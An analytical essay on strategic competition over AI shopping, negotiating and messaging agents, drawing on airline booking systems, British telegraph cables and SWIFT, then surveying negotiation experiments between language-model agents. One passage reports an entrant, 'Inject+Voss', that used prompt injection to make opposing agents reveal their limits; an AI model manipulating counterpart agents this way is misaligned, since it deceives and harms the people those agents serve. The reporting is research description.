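# Strategic competition over AI systems that mediate negotiations, purchases and communications

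## What AI mediation is and how control over it becomes power

AI mediation is the use of an AI system to handle part of a negotiation, purchase or communication between two or more parties. Examples include shopping assistants that choose goods for a customer, programs that negotiate contracts, and tools that draft or sort email. Whoever runs such a system gains some influence over other people's dealings. How much influence they gain, and whether firms and governments will fight over it, depends on details that a single purchase illustrates fairly well.

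### One pair of running shoes

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells the assistant on her phone to buy running shoes in size 40, for under €120, with delivery by Friday. In July 2026 she would have had to complete the purchase herself. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion by France's competition regulator on the market for AI agents, describes assistants that recommended a product and then sent the shopper to the shop's own site to confirm and pay. In the United States, American Express had begun building tools to handle the whole process. It is worth tracing in full because a different company can alter or stop the purchase at nearly every step.

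The request goes to an assistant, whose owner writes the standing instructions that set how it answers and which tools it can use. OpenAI owns ChatGPT, Google owns Gemini and Anthropic owns Claude, and these three companies had more than 84% of the world market for assistants in May 2026, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The model, which is the trained network that interprets the request and composes the reply, may belong to a different company. For example, Amazon's shopping assistant runs partly on Anthropic's Claude, and Apple uses models from OpenAI and Google. To find shoes, the assistant also searches the web, often through an index that Google or Microsoft owns.

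All this happens on an operating system, such as Google's Android or Apple's iOS, or in a browser. Its owner decides which assistant comes preinstalled and how much access rival assistants get to the phone's other apps. The shop, which may be Amazon or the shoe brand's own site, can admit outside agents or try to keep them out. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court over this. Agent and shop also need a shared format for prices, baskets and orders, called an agent protocol. Google leads one coalition's version, and OpenAI wrote another with the payments company Stripe.

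The agent pays with a stand-in credential, so it never holds the live card number. Visa and Mastercard attach conditions to these credentials inside their own networks, before any shop sees the order. The law applies at every stage. UK consumer law, for example, applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). A government can also order a supplier to withdraw a model.

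The law firm FBT Gibbons calls this arrangement an access stack and points out that a valid order can still fail. A private company in the stack can refuse to deal with the shopper's agent even if she has proved her identity, authorised the agent and funded the card. No company owns the entire stack. Google comes closest, with a model, an assistant, a search index, a browser, an operating system and a leading role in a protocol, but it still needs other companies to supply the shoes and the card network.

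### Whose agent is it?

The person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI agent acts is its principal. An agent that acts for one principal, against or alongside others, is a delegate. Both ideas come from an older literature on human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the common law and the economics of delegation problems. In common law, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The problems Kolt identifies also arise in the shoe purchase. The agent has information that the shopper lacks, such as which shops it never opened, it has discretion because hundreds of pairs would satisfy her instructions, and its loyalty may be in doubt.

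A software agent's loyalty can be divided because it has an owner as well as a user it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, as cited in LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, distinguishes "bowling-shoe" agents from "bring-your-own" agents. A platform or retailer builds the first kind and lends it to customers, so the builder has a reason to make it favour the seller. The second kind follows the customer from shop to shop and works from her preferences, but she has to configure it and some shops may not accept it. ChatGPT and Gemini fall somewhere in between, because no retailer owns them but somebody has to pay for them. OpenAI began testing advertisements for some American users in February 2026, while Anthropic said it intended to keep Claude ad-free and Perplexity dropped its own trials for fear of losing users' trust.

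A neutral mediator is an AI system that serves all parties to an interaction and favours none. If the shoes fell apart after a week, it might take accounts from the shopper and the shop and then propose a refund. The shopper's delegate is supposed to take her side, but a mediator that did so would be failing at its job. The same model could fill either role, depending on whom its operator sets it up to serve.

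An AI mediator can change what passes between the parties, for example by suggesting a different shoe to a buyer or rewording a complaint. Somebody can tap or cut a telephone line, but the line itself carries whatever the parties put into it. The ability to change the content is the main thing that AI adds to the older practice of controlling a route between other people.

### Observing, excluding and steering

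An intermediary's owner may hold three powers: observing, excluding and steering. Observing means learning what passes between the parties, including what they would rather keep private. Excluding means denying someone access to the other parties, or setting the terms of that access. Steering means changing an outcome by altering what the intermediary shows, ranks, proposes or writes. The examples below are invented, but they require only existing technology.

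| | In a negotiation | In a purchase | In a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observe** | The owner learns the lowest price a seller would accept | The owner sees every shoe the shopper turned down | The owner can read the angry draft as well as the polite version sent |
| **Exclude** | A supplier's agent cannot enter the bidding | A shop's goods never reach the list of options | A filter drops a sender's mail before anybody sees it |
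| **Steer** | The system proposes a split that favours one side | The owner's own brand comes first | A drafting tool turns a refusal into a "maybe" |

An owner can also combine these powers. For example, an owner who has observed the €120 limit can steer the shopper to a pair priced at €119. Self-preferencing means using the intermediary to favour the owner's own products or interests, which can be done through steering or exclusion.

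Exclusion can be partial. FBT Gibbons distinguishes outright refusal from conditional entry, where an agent must, for example, identify itself or carry approved credentials, and from what the firm calls forced pathway design, where agents may enter only by a route the gatekeeper has built. The firm suspects that the forced pathway will matter most, because it lets agentic shopping go ahead while the gatekeeper keeps control of how it develops. That seems plausible. Some conditions will also have honest reasons, such as fraud prevention, and outsiders will find it hard to tell a safety rule from a commercial one.

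A shop knows when it has been shut out of an AI assistant, but it is much harder to notice when the assistant steers customers towards other shops. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that persistent personalisation could make steering even harder to notice, because each customer could be shown something different. In a small test, staff at the Autorité de la concurrence put 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-ups to ChatGPT and Gemini, on electronics, household appliances, accommodation and transport, and recorded which sources each one cited. The two drew on markedly different mixes of sources, as BTW Media reported. The regulator disclaims any statistical significance, and the difference is not evidence that anyone intended it. Still, the choice of assistant apparently affects which shops a customer sees, and an assistant's owner could use that influence to steer customers.

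It is less clear whether the law would catch such an owner. The Competition and Markets Authority thinks an agent probably breaks UK law if it steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. LaMontagne quotes Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, who worries that without a disclosure rule, a platform can take money for a recommendation and never mention it. They can both be right, because a ban is hard to enforce when nobody can see the conduct it prohibits.

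### What control is worth, and what weakens it

Control over AI shopping agents brings only modest power for now. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, AI agents supplied less than 5% of the traffic to shopping sites in France, a share projected to reach 20 to 25% by 2030. Surveys of what people do before they buy give much higher figures. Visa Acceptance Solutions, which sells payment services in this market, found that 48% of online shoppers had used some form of AI to research their latest purchase. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* puts the sample at 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and reports that trust fell as the agent got closer to payment. The two figures cover different countries and measure different things, since a shopper can take an assistant's advice and then go to the shop herself. AI therefore mostly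 influences what people consider, and so far has little influence over what they pay for.

Several things could make the position worth more, and the most important is probably being the default. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners in France use, and Meta has put its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has three billion users worldwide. One company told the French regulator that an assistant's main obstacle was often access to users rather than the quality of its model. Data comes next, because a heavily used assistant collects more questions and reactions, which its owner can use to improve it.

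Switching to a different AI system becomes harder with time. A shopper who switches loses the stored history that let the old assistant account for her shoe size and bad knee, and a company has to retrain staff and rebuild its connections to other software.

Network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people join it, are weaker for AI assistants than for social media. A ChatGPT user doesn't benefit directly when her neighbour uses it too. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, found only indirect effects. The stronger one is that a large audience attracts software developers, advertisers and payment firms, whose services then make the assistant more useful.

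However, OpenAI and Anthropic both became large without owning a phone operating system or an office suite, so control over defaults is not decisive. Free versions make it easy to use several assistants at once, and many people do. Developers who don't want to depend on a supplier can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 the best of these came close to the leading closed models in performance, though the French regulator doubted that they would be enough to keep a developer competitive in the long run.

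Switching assistants has also become easier. Since March 2026, Anthropic has promoted a tool for new Claude users. The user pastes a prewritten request into her old assistant, asking it to write out what it has stored about her, and then copies the answer into Claude. Google introduced a very similar tool for Gemini. The company that runs the old assistant could block these transfers by instructing it to refuse the request, and the tools don't help someone who wants to keep two assistants synchronized.

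These limits protect some parties more than others. An open-weight model frees a developer from depending on a model supplier, but it doesn't help get the developer's assistant onto people's phones. Using several assistants is helpful for comparing advice but less useful for taking action, since a purchase needs only one agent. If each shopper settles on a single agent as they delegate more, that agent becomes the only way to reach them. Shops would then have to accept every agent provider's terms or lose access to that provider's users, even though any one shopper could switch agents in an afternoon.

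*AI Agents under the DMA*, Bostoen and Krämer's report on the EU's Digital Markets Act, distinguishes foreclosure *of* AI agents, where the owner of an operating system shuts out rivals to its favoured assistant, from foreclosure *by* AI agents that have grown powerful enough to become gatekeepers themselves. A firm whose agent is shut out at first could later use it to shut out others.

### When rivalry becomes something worse

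Most competition over AI intermediaries is ordinary commercial rivalry, in which firms try to win users and sales with a better or cheaper assistant, for example by cutting the price of ChatGPT. It becomes a strategic contest when a firm or state wants control of an intermediary for the leverage it gives over those who depend on it, or wants to keep that leverage from a rival. A retailer that blocks other companies' agents while launching its own has probably started such a contest, even if it also has sound security reasons for blocking them.

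Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, argue that states try to assert authority over AI companies while relying on them to build the states' own capacity. A contest between firms can therefore become a contest between states even if no one decides that it should.

Destabilising competition is narrower than strategic competition. It requires that the steps one side takes to protect itself leave others more exposed, so that they respond with similar steps and each response prompts another. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma. Strategic competition can be unfair, or expensive for the people caught in it, and still be stable.

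Four questions sort one from another, and the later cases will have to answer them:

- Who gains control?
- Over whom?
- How easily can the dependent party leave?
- Do rivals respond by escalating?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). By 1 July, the department had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, and Anthropic had restored access (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

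The US government exercised control here at the model layer. Its control formally applied to foreigners but in practice reached every customer, including any developer whose assistant ran on those two models. Leaving was easy for developers who already used several suppliers but hard for those who had built on one. As for escalation, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told the press that depending too heavily on one company or on foreign countries for critical technology is never good. The Commission kept talking to all the suppliers while encouraging investment in Europe.

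The order demonstrated a strategic power, whether or not anyone in Washington was thinking about leverage. It did not set off a spiral of retaliation. European spending on European models takes nothing away from American users, but if Europe had ordered American assistants removed from European phones, American firms would have had a reason to ask Washington to respond in kind.

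## Earlier contests over airline booking systems, telegraph cables and SWIFT

Airlines, navies and finance ministries fought over intermediaries long before AI. In the early 1980s American Airlines used its booking system to steer travel agents towards its own flights. Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables in 1914 and read the messages Germany then sent by other routes. Since 2001 the United States has used SWIFT, the service through which banks send one another payment instructions, to trace terrorists' money and to isolate Iran. These contests ran for years, and there are good records of how owners used their control of these systems and how the people who depended on the systems responded.

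### Eight flights on a screen

From the mid-1970s, several US airlines installed computer terminals in travel agents' offices. The agent typed in a route and a time, and the system listed flights with their fares and free seats, took the booking and printed the ticket. American's system was Sabre and United's was Apollo. *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a Seventh Circuit appeals ruling, explains that both also listed competitors' flights because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had more than one system. By then 43% of travel agencies, measured by revenue, used Sabre and another 27% used Apollo.

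A screen could show only eight flights, so each system needed a formula to rank them. An owner could bias the formula by adding a penalty to its rivals' flights. In a hypothetical example the judges gave, the penalty is 30 minutes and a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. Apollo, United's system, treats Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30, so it lists United's first. The screen still shows the true departure times, and a moderately alert agent can read them. But many customers don't mind leaving 25 minutes later, and enough such tricks could push a better flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only by pressing another key.

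American Airlines' own research in the early 1980s found that travel agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. This was partly because the top flight was often the best match, and partly because of position alone, which the airlines knew was valuable. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place".

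The advantage was hard to measure. A 1983 analysis for United concluded that equipping a travel agent with Apollo, rather than with another airline's system, would raise United's revenues by 13%, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. United later argued that only about half of this was new business, and that the rest was business it would have lost if a competitor had signed up the same agent. United also told the Senate that Apollo earned a return of 5% a year, while consultants working for eleven competing airlines put the figure above 150%. The GAO thought United's estimate was probably too low and parts of the consultants' calculation too high, but it had too little data to produce its own estimate.

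### The 1984 rules and the ways round them

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned biased displays with rules that took effect in November 1984. A system could no longer use an airline's identity to select or rank flights in its main display. Owners also had to charge every airline the same booking fees and sell the marketing data from their systems at a reasonable price. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

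Some owners adapted by keeping the main display unbiased and adding biased secondary displays, which the rules didn't cover and which regulators formally banned only in 1992. A subtler method was to choose ranking criteria that looked neutral but suited the owner's network. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes how this worked at Denver, where United dominated. Apollo ranked connections on a single airline, which most travellers prefer, above connections between two airlines, but it counted a small commuter airline that flew under United's code as part of United. An agent booking a trip through Denver therefore saw the connection from the commuter airline's turboprop to a United flight listed well above the connection from Frontier's jet to the same United flight. Frontier complained that many agents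 never learned of its service.

The department responded to this and a similar complaint with two narrow requirements. Each system had to offer at least one display without the preference for single-airline connections, and every display had to either give real weight to total journey time or favour flights without a change of plane. The department postponed a broader rule that would have required ranking criteria to be rationally linked to what consumers want. Regulators had earlier doubted that there was a single best way to list flights, and they didn't want to second-guess every formula.

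The airlines on the list also learned to exploit the formulas. Many sold a journey with a change of planes under a single flight number, which moved it up the list. Each leg had its own entry too, so the journey took up more of the screen and pushed competitors off it. In 1991 American asked the government to stop this practice and acknowledged doing it too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airline Seeks Reservation Reform*.

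The rules probably ended the crudest penalties, but owning a system remained valuable. The Department of Transportation (1988) studied the five airline-owned systems and found that their owners still received substantial extra revenue. GAO told Congress that the department attributed this to a "halo effect", meaning that agents favoured the airline whose system they used because the two did business together. Four years later GAO described differences that were harder to see than a biased list. Agents could sometimes get information and book flights more easily and reliably for the system's owner than for other airlines. The companies running the two largest systems replied that these differences barely affected bookings and that they were removing them anyway.

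American and United complied with the rule on equal fees by setting uniform fees that were several times what some airlines had paid before. They could charge this much because a travel agent needed only one system, but an airline that relied on agents needed to be in all of them. The systems competed hard for agents, and by 2002 they were paying them an average of $1 to $1.50 per booking while collecting about $11 per ticket from airlines. Shops would be in the airlines' position if each shopper came to rely on one AI agent.

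The European Community adopted its own code of conduct in 1989 and revised it in 2009. The American rules mainly listed factors that rankings could not use, but the European code also required the main display to list nonstop flights first, by departure time, and then other options, by total journey time. Prescribing the order leaves a system's owner less room to choose criteria that suit it, but it relies on officials knowing what travellers want and on most travellers wanting the same thing.

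The American rules on airline booking systems ended in 2004. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) explains that the main justification for the rules had always been the airlines' ownership of the systems, and by then every US airline had sold its stake. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites. They offered some discount fares only there, which gave them bargaining power, and two of the systems had cut their fees to get those fares. Most of the rules lapsed in January, but the department kept the ban on biased displays for another six months because it expected that some systems might otherwise start selling better display positions.

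Divestment removed the reason to favour an owner's flights, but a booking system that no airline owned could still use its ranking to earn money or put pressure on an airline. Travelers United, a consumer group, described a travel agent's screen with two "sponsored" Delta flights at the top, neither at the requested time. Travel Agent Central's *ASTA Issues Statement on American Airlines/Sabre Announcement* reported that Sabre, which American had created, later announced a plan to "de-preference" American's flights in some of the systems it served.

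### Britain's cables

The telegraph gave Britain a similar advantage over other countries. At the start of the twentieth century, British companies owned more than half of the world's submarine cables, and London was the centre of trade finance and insurance. *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) draws on the historian Nicholas Lambert's account of British plans to use this near monopoly to disrupt enemy economies. Germany saw the danger and tried to develop wireless to bypass the cables.

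Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany could still use wireless, which anyone with a receiver could pick up, or ask neutral countries to carry its messages on their cables, many of which passed through Britain. Cutting the cables had therefore moved German messages onto routes where British codebreakers could read them.

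In the most famous case, in January 1917, the German foreign minister Arthur Zimmermann proposed an alliance to Mexico if the United States entered the war, and offered to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent the coded message to his embassy in Washington over a cable that the US government had let German diplomats use, supposedly for peace talks. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers copied the message and decoded it.

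Britain couldn't explain how it had obtained the Zimmermann telegram without admitting that it read American diplomatic traffic, so it acquired a second copy in Mexico City, which the German embassy in Washington had forwarded by commercial telegraph. American newspapers published the text on 1 March 1917, and the United States declared war on 6 April, though German submarine attacks on shipping mattered at least as much. Britain protected its secret because reading a cable's traffic, unlike cutting the cable, is useful only while the victim is unaware of it and keeps using the cable.

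### How a banks' cooperative became a tool of sanctions

Banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on a single bank's messaging system. In the early 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a system for messages between banks and hoped to sell it to others. European banks and the bank's American competitors built a shared one instead. They based the cooperative near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London, and it sent its first message in 1977. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

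The banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on one competitor, and nearly all of them came to depend on SWIFT itself. No single bank could use it against the others, but governments could. In 1992, an international anti-money-laundering body asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks.

That defence collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena SWIFT's data. SWIFT was in a weak position to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used those records to map terrorist networks, including payments between other countries. When Europeans concerned about civil liberties later challenged the programme, the US government sent its secretaries of state and the Treasury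 to defend it. According to Farrell and Newman, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted it as long as Washington shared what it found.

About nineteen Iranian banks were using SWIFT, and an American pressure group campaigned to have them removed. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited SWIFT from serving the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Reconnecting the banks became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, so the measure gave the governments negotiating with Iran something to trade.

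In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and again threatened to sanction SWIFT, this time against the EU's wishes. SWIFT, a cooperative under Belgian law, complied by cutting off key Iranian institutions, and said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

### Weaponised interdependence and the case against using it

Farrell and Newman developed their theory of weaponised interdependence largely from SWIFT and the internet. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The theory starts from the observation that newcomers to a network tend to connect to members that already have many connections. In the simplest model, a bank with ten links is ten times as likely to attract the next member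 as a bank with one link. Members with a small early lead therefore grow into hubs, and leaving a hub is hard unless many others leave at the same time.

A state with authority over a hub can then observe others by collecting the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also exclude others from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Their theory does not cover steering, for which the airline booking systems are a better guide.

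Besides jurisdiction over a hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with the internet. The United States collected enormous amounts of foreign data from American technology and telecommunications companies without needing its allies' consent. But it rarely tried to cut other countries off from those companies, partly because it believed an open internet served its interests and partly because it lacked the necessary laws and agencies. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that the United States now has them for AI models.

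The main objection to using this power is that it encourages others to build networks that bypass the hub. Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expect networks to become less lopsided over time anyway, as new hubs appear. Farrell and Newman disagree with that prediction but accept the narrower point: states stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose from it, and every use of the power adds to their losses. Vladimir Putin made the same argument in 2014, after Western politicians had talked of expelling Russia from SWIFT. He said the Americans were cutting off the branch they sat on. In 2018 Germany's foreign minister raised the idea of separate European payment channels.

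Several governments built alternatives to SWIFT, with modest results so far. Russia's central bank began work on its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014. SPFS kept domestic payments moving after the EU cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2022, but few foreign banks have joined, and the US Treasury has threatened to sanction those that do. In 2015 China launched CIPS, which settles international payments in renminbi. CIPS has grown quickly, though many banks that use it still send their instructions over SWIFT. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to support trade with Iran, and closed it in 2023 after a single transaction.

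The objection therefore seems right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed. Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, think a real shift would require American allies to leave, since they have the wealth and institutions to run a rival hub. These responses have also been mostly defensive. A Russian payment network weakens the next round of sanctions but doesn't expose American banks to any new threat, so it doesn't amount to a security dilemma.

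Shoppers and developers may find AI assistants easier to bypass than banks found SWIFT, because a bank gains little from a messaging service that its counterparties don't use. Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has no single point of control because it has so many suppliers. Developers choosing an AI model similarly have many suppliers to choose from.

### An intermediary that writes

The analogy is weakest on content, because information passed through the earlier systems unaltered. Sabre reordered a list of flights, but the fares and times on it were still accurate. SWIFT either delivered a payment instruction as the bank had written it or refused to deliver it. British codebreakers read Zimmermann's telegram but did not change the wording. An AI system can write the offer itself, choose which facts to mention and argue for one option over another.

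This makes a ban like the one of 1984 harder to apply. The Civil Aeronautics Board could tell the owners to remove the airline's identity from the formula, but a language model that recommends shoes has no short list of factors for a regulator to inspect. Investigators could still test its behaviour, for example by submitting the same request many times with the brand names swapped. But the Denver case suggests that an owner could comply and keep most of the benefit by telling the model to favour a defensible quality that its own products have, such as fast delivery.

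Evidence of bias would also be harder to collect from an assistant that personalises its answers, because there would be no shared list to show regulators. Travel agents who searched Apollo for the same route and time could see much the same list, so Frontier could show regulators where its flights appeared.

Display bias worked because busy travel agents with eight-line screens didn't want to press another key to see more flights. An AI shopping assistant doesn't get tired, and could read all the options on a retailer's site and ignore their order. That would make Sabre's biased ordering nearly useless, provided that the assistant acts in the customer's interest. But if the assistant's owner has taken over the roles of both Sabre and the travel agent, no independent intermediary is left to notice that a flight has been moved down the list.

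Persuasion could also sway people whom ranking could not. The 30-minute penalty worked on travellers who didn't care whether they left at 12:00 or 12:25, but a traveller who insisted on noon would still get the Frontier flight, because the agent could find it on the list. An AI assistant that favoured United could tell that traveller that the later flight is usually less crowded, which might change their mind.

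## What a stronger negotiating agent is worth

An AI agent that can persuade a traveller to take a later flight can also negotiate a price. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). If one side's agent negotiates better than the other's, firms have a reason to compete for the best agent and perhaps to keep it from their rivals. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the better agent gains and how long its lead lasts.

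In a simple sale, a seller has an item that cost her 60, and a buyer would pay up to 100 for it. The difference of 40 is the surplus, and the price determines how they divide it. At a price of 80, they split it evenly and each gains 20. If the seller's stronger agent gets her 60% of the surplus, the price rises to 84 and the buyer's gain falls to 16.

The surplus can also grow if the two sides discuss more than the price. Suppose a mediator discovers that the buyer doesn't mind waiting a week and that later delivery saves the seller 10. Her cost falls to 50, and the surplus rises to 50. If she takes 60% of it, at a price of 80, the buyer still gets 20, as he did from the original even split. So having the weaker agent doesn't necessarily leave him worse off than before, though an even split of the larger surplus would have given him 25. Negotiation researchers call enlarging the surplus "creating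 value" and taking a share of it "claiming value".

### Hundreds of agents, one model

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to find out which instructions make an agent negotiate well. Entrants wrote standing instructions, called prompts, and tested them on practice sales. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed. Each agent then negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer.

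An early draft reported about 120,000 negotiations. The latest version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026, covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites the study as covering 182,812 negotiations between agents from 286 prompt writers.

The researchers scored each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy towards the other side. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and so they earned more on average in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the parties had several terms to trade. When they reached a deal, however, they got a smaller share of the value than colder agents. Dominant agents got a larger share. In the example, a seller's warm agent might settle for 78 but lose fewer sales.

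An agent that planned before bargaining did especially well. Its prompt had it work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities first, and keep this reasoning hidden. The agent earned the most points in the tenancy and job negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, and received the second-highest ratings in the competition from opponents for the experience of negotiating with it. This is only one entry, and the researchers did not test planning separately from the rest of the prompt.

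Another agent, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value. It used prompt injection (text that manipulates another model into ignoring its instructions) to make opponents reveal what they would accept. The competition also counted opponents' satisfaction ratings, which put the agent in the bottom 12% and hurt its overall ranking. A real seller who never expects to meet the buyer again would not face this penalty.

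### Strong models against weak ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead kept the instructions the same and varied the model. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, negotiated over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

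The researchers then compared three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself. When a weaker model was the seller, it received 7 to 14% less, and GPT-3.5 did worst.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) and the researchers both describe the 14% as lost profit, but the researchers calculated it from the average payment. The seller's costs don't fall with the price, so profit must fall by more than 14%. In the example, a price 14% below 80 is just under 69, and the seller's gain falls from 20 to less than 9. But the comparison covers only 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so it mostly reflects expensive property. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025.

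Some of the failures had little to do with haggling skill. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went over its budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Other buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early, despite instructions not to, and paid more than the retail price. Some kept haggling after the seller had stated a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

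Even without such mistakes, agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A shopper who tells her assistant she can spend up to €120 may therefore get a smaller discount, even if the shop never learns the figure.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents of unequal strength trade real people's belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its San Francisco employees $100 each to spend in an office market. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then their agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

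The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the $20 average price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same person for $65.

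The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, employees rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. This was a small market among colleagues, and strangers with more at stake might examine their deals more closely. But if customers can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have no reason to switch to a better one, and competition between agent providers won't do much to protect them.

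Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices in Project Deal, after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This seems to conflict with the competition, where the differences in results came from the prompts. The likely explanation is that a tested plan is a much stronger instruction than "negotiate hard". The competition's entrants refined and tested their prompts over several days, while Anthropic's employees answered questions for less than ten minutes.

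### The best model is not always the best bargainer

Liang and Xu also question whether a firm should simply buy the most capable model. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Capability clearly helped the agents avoid mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the companies' flagship models never did.

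Among one company's models, the more capable one also claimed somewhat more of the surplus. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% against a GPT-5.2 seller, while the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But this pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's highly capable flagship Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships. Qwen models were apparently soft sellers in general, since the buyer got 70% on average when they negotiated with each other, compared with 40% for OpenAI's models.

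The agents' patience settings, which anyone can change for free, affected the split most. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value to treat as lost with each round of delay. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. A company could therefore pay for a better model and lose more from a poor patience setting than it gains from the model.

*LLM Rationalis?*, an earlier comparison of people with four leading models, found that more capable models were no better at negotiating. The models made extreme offers and failed to adapt to which side had more leverage. This seems to conflict with the results from Project Deal. Together, the experiments suggest that capability usually helps but doesn't reliably predict how two particular models will divide a surplus.

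Specialised training can matter more than model size. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by bargaining repeatedly and being scored on its deals. As a buyer facing GPT-5.4, it extracted more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 did in the same role. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller model of the same size that learned to sound out several buyers before settling. It outperformed leading general models, though by a smaller margin in unfamiliar settings.

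*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive offers. A firm that builds its own negotiating agent may therefore get better deals than a rival that rents the best general model.

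How much an agent earns also depends on how involved its user is. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Both sides always used the same model. In some runs, another AI model played the user of one side and could give guidance, answer the agent's questions and veto the final deal. That side earned 13.7% more on average than when neither side had a user. A user who sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you" added nothing, and one who gave guidance only at the start added 7%.

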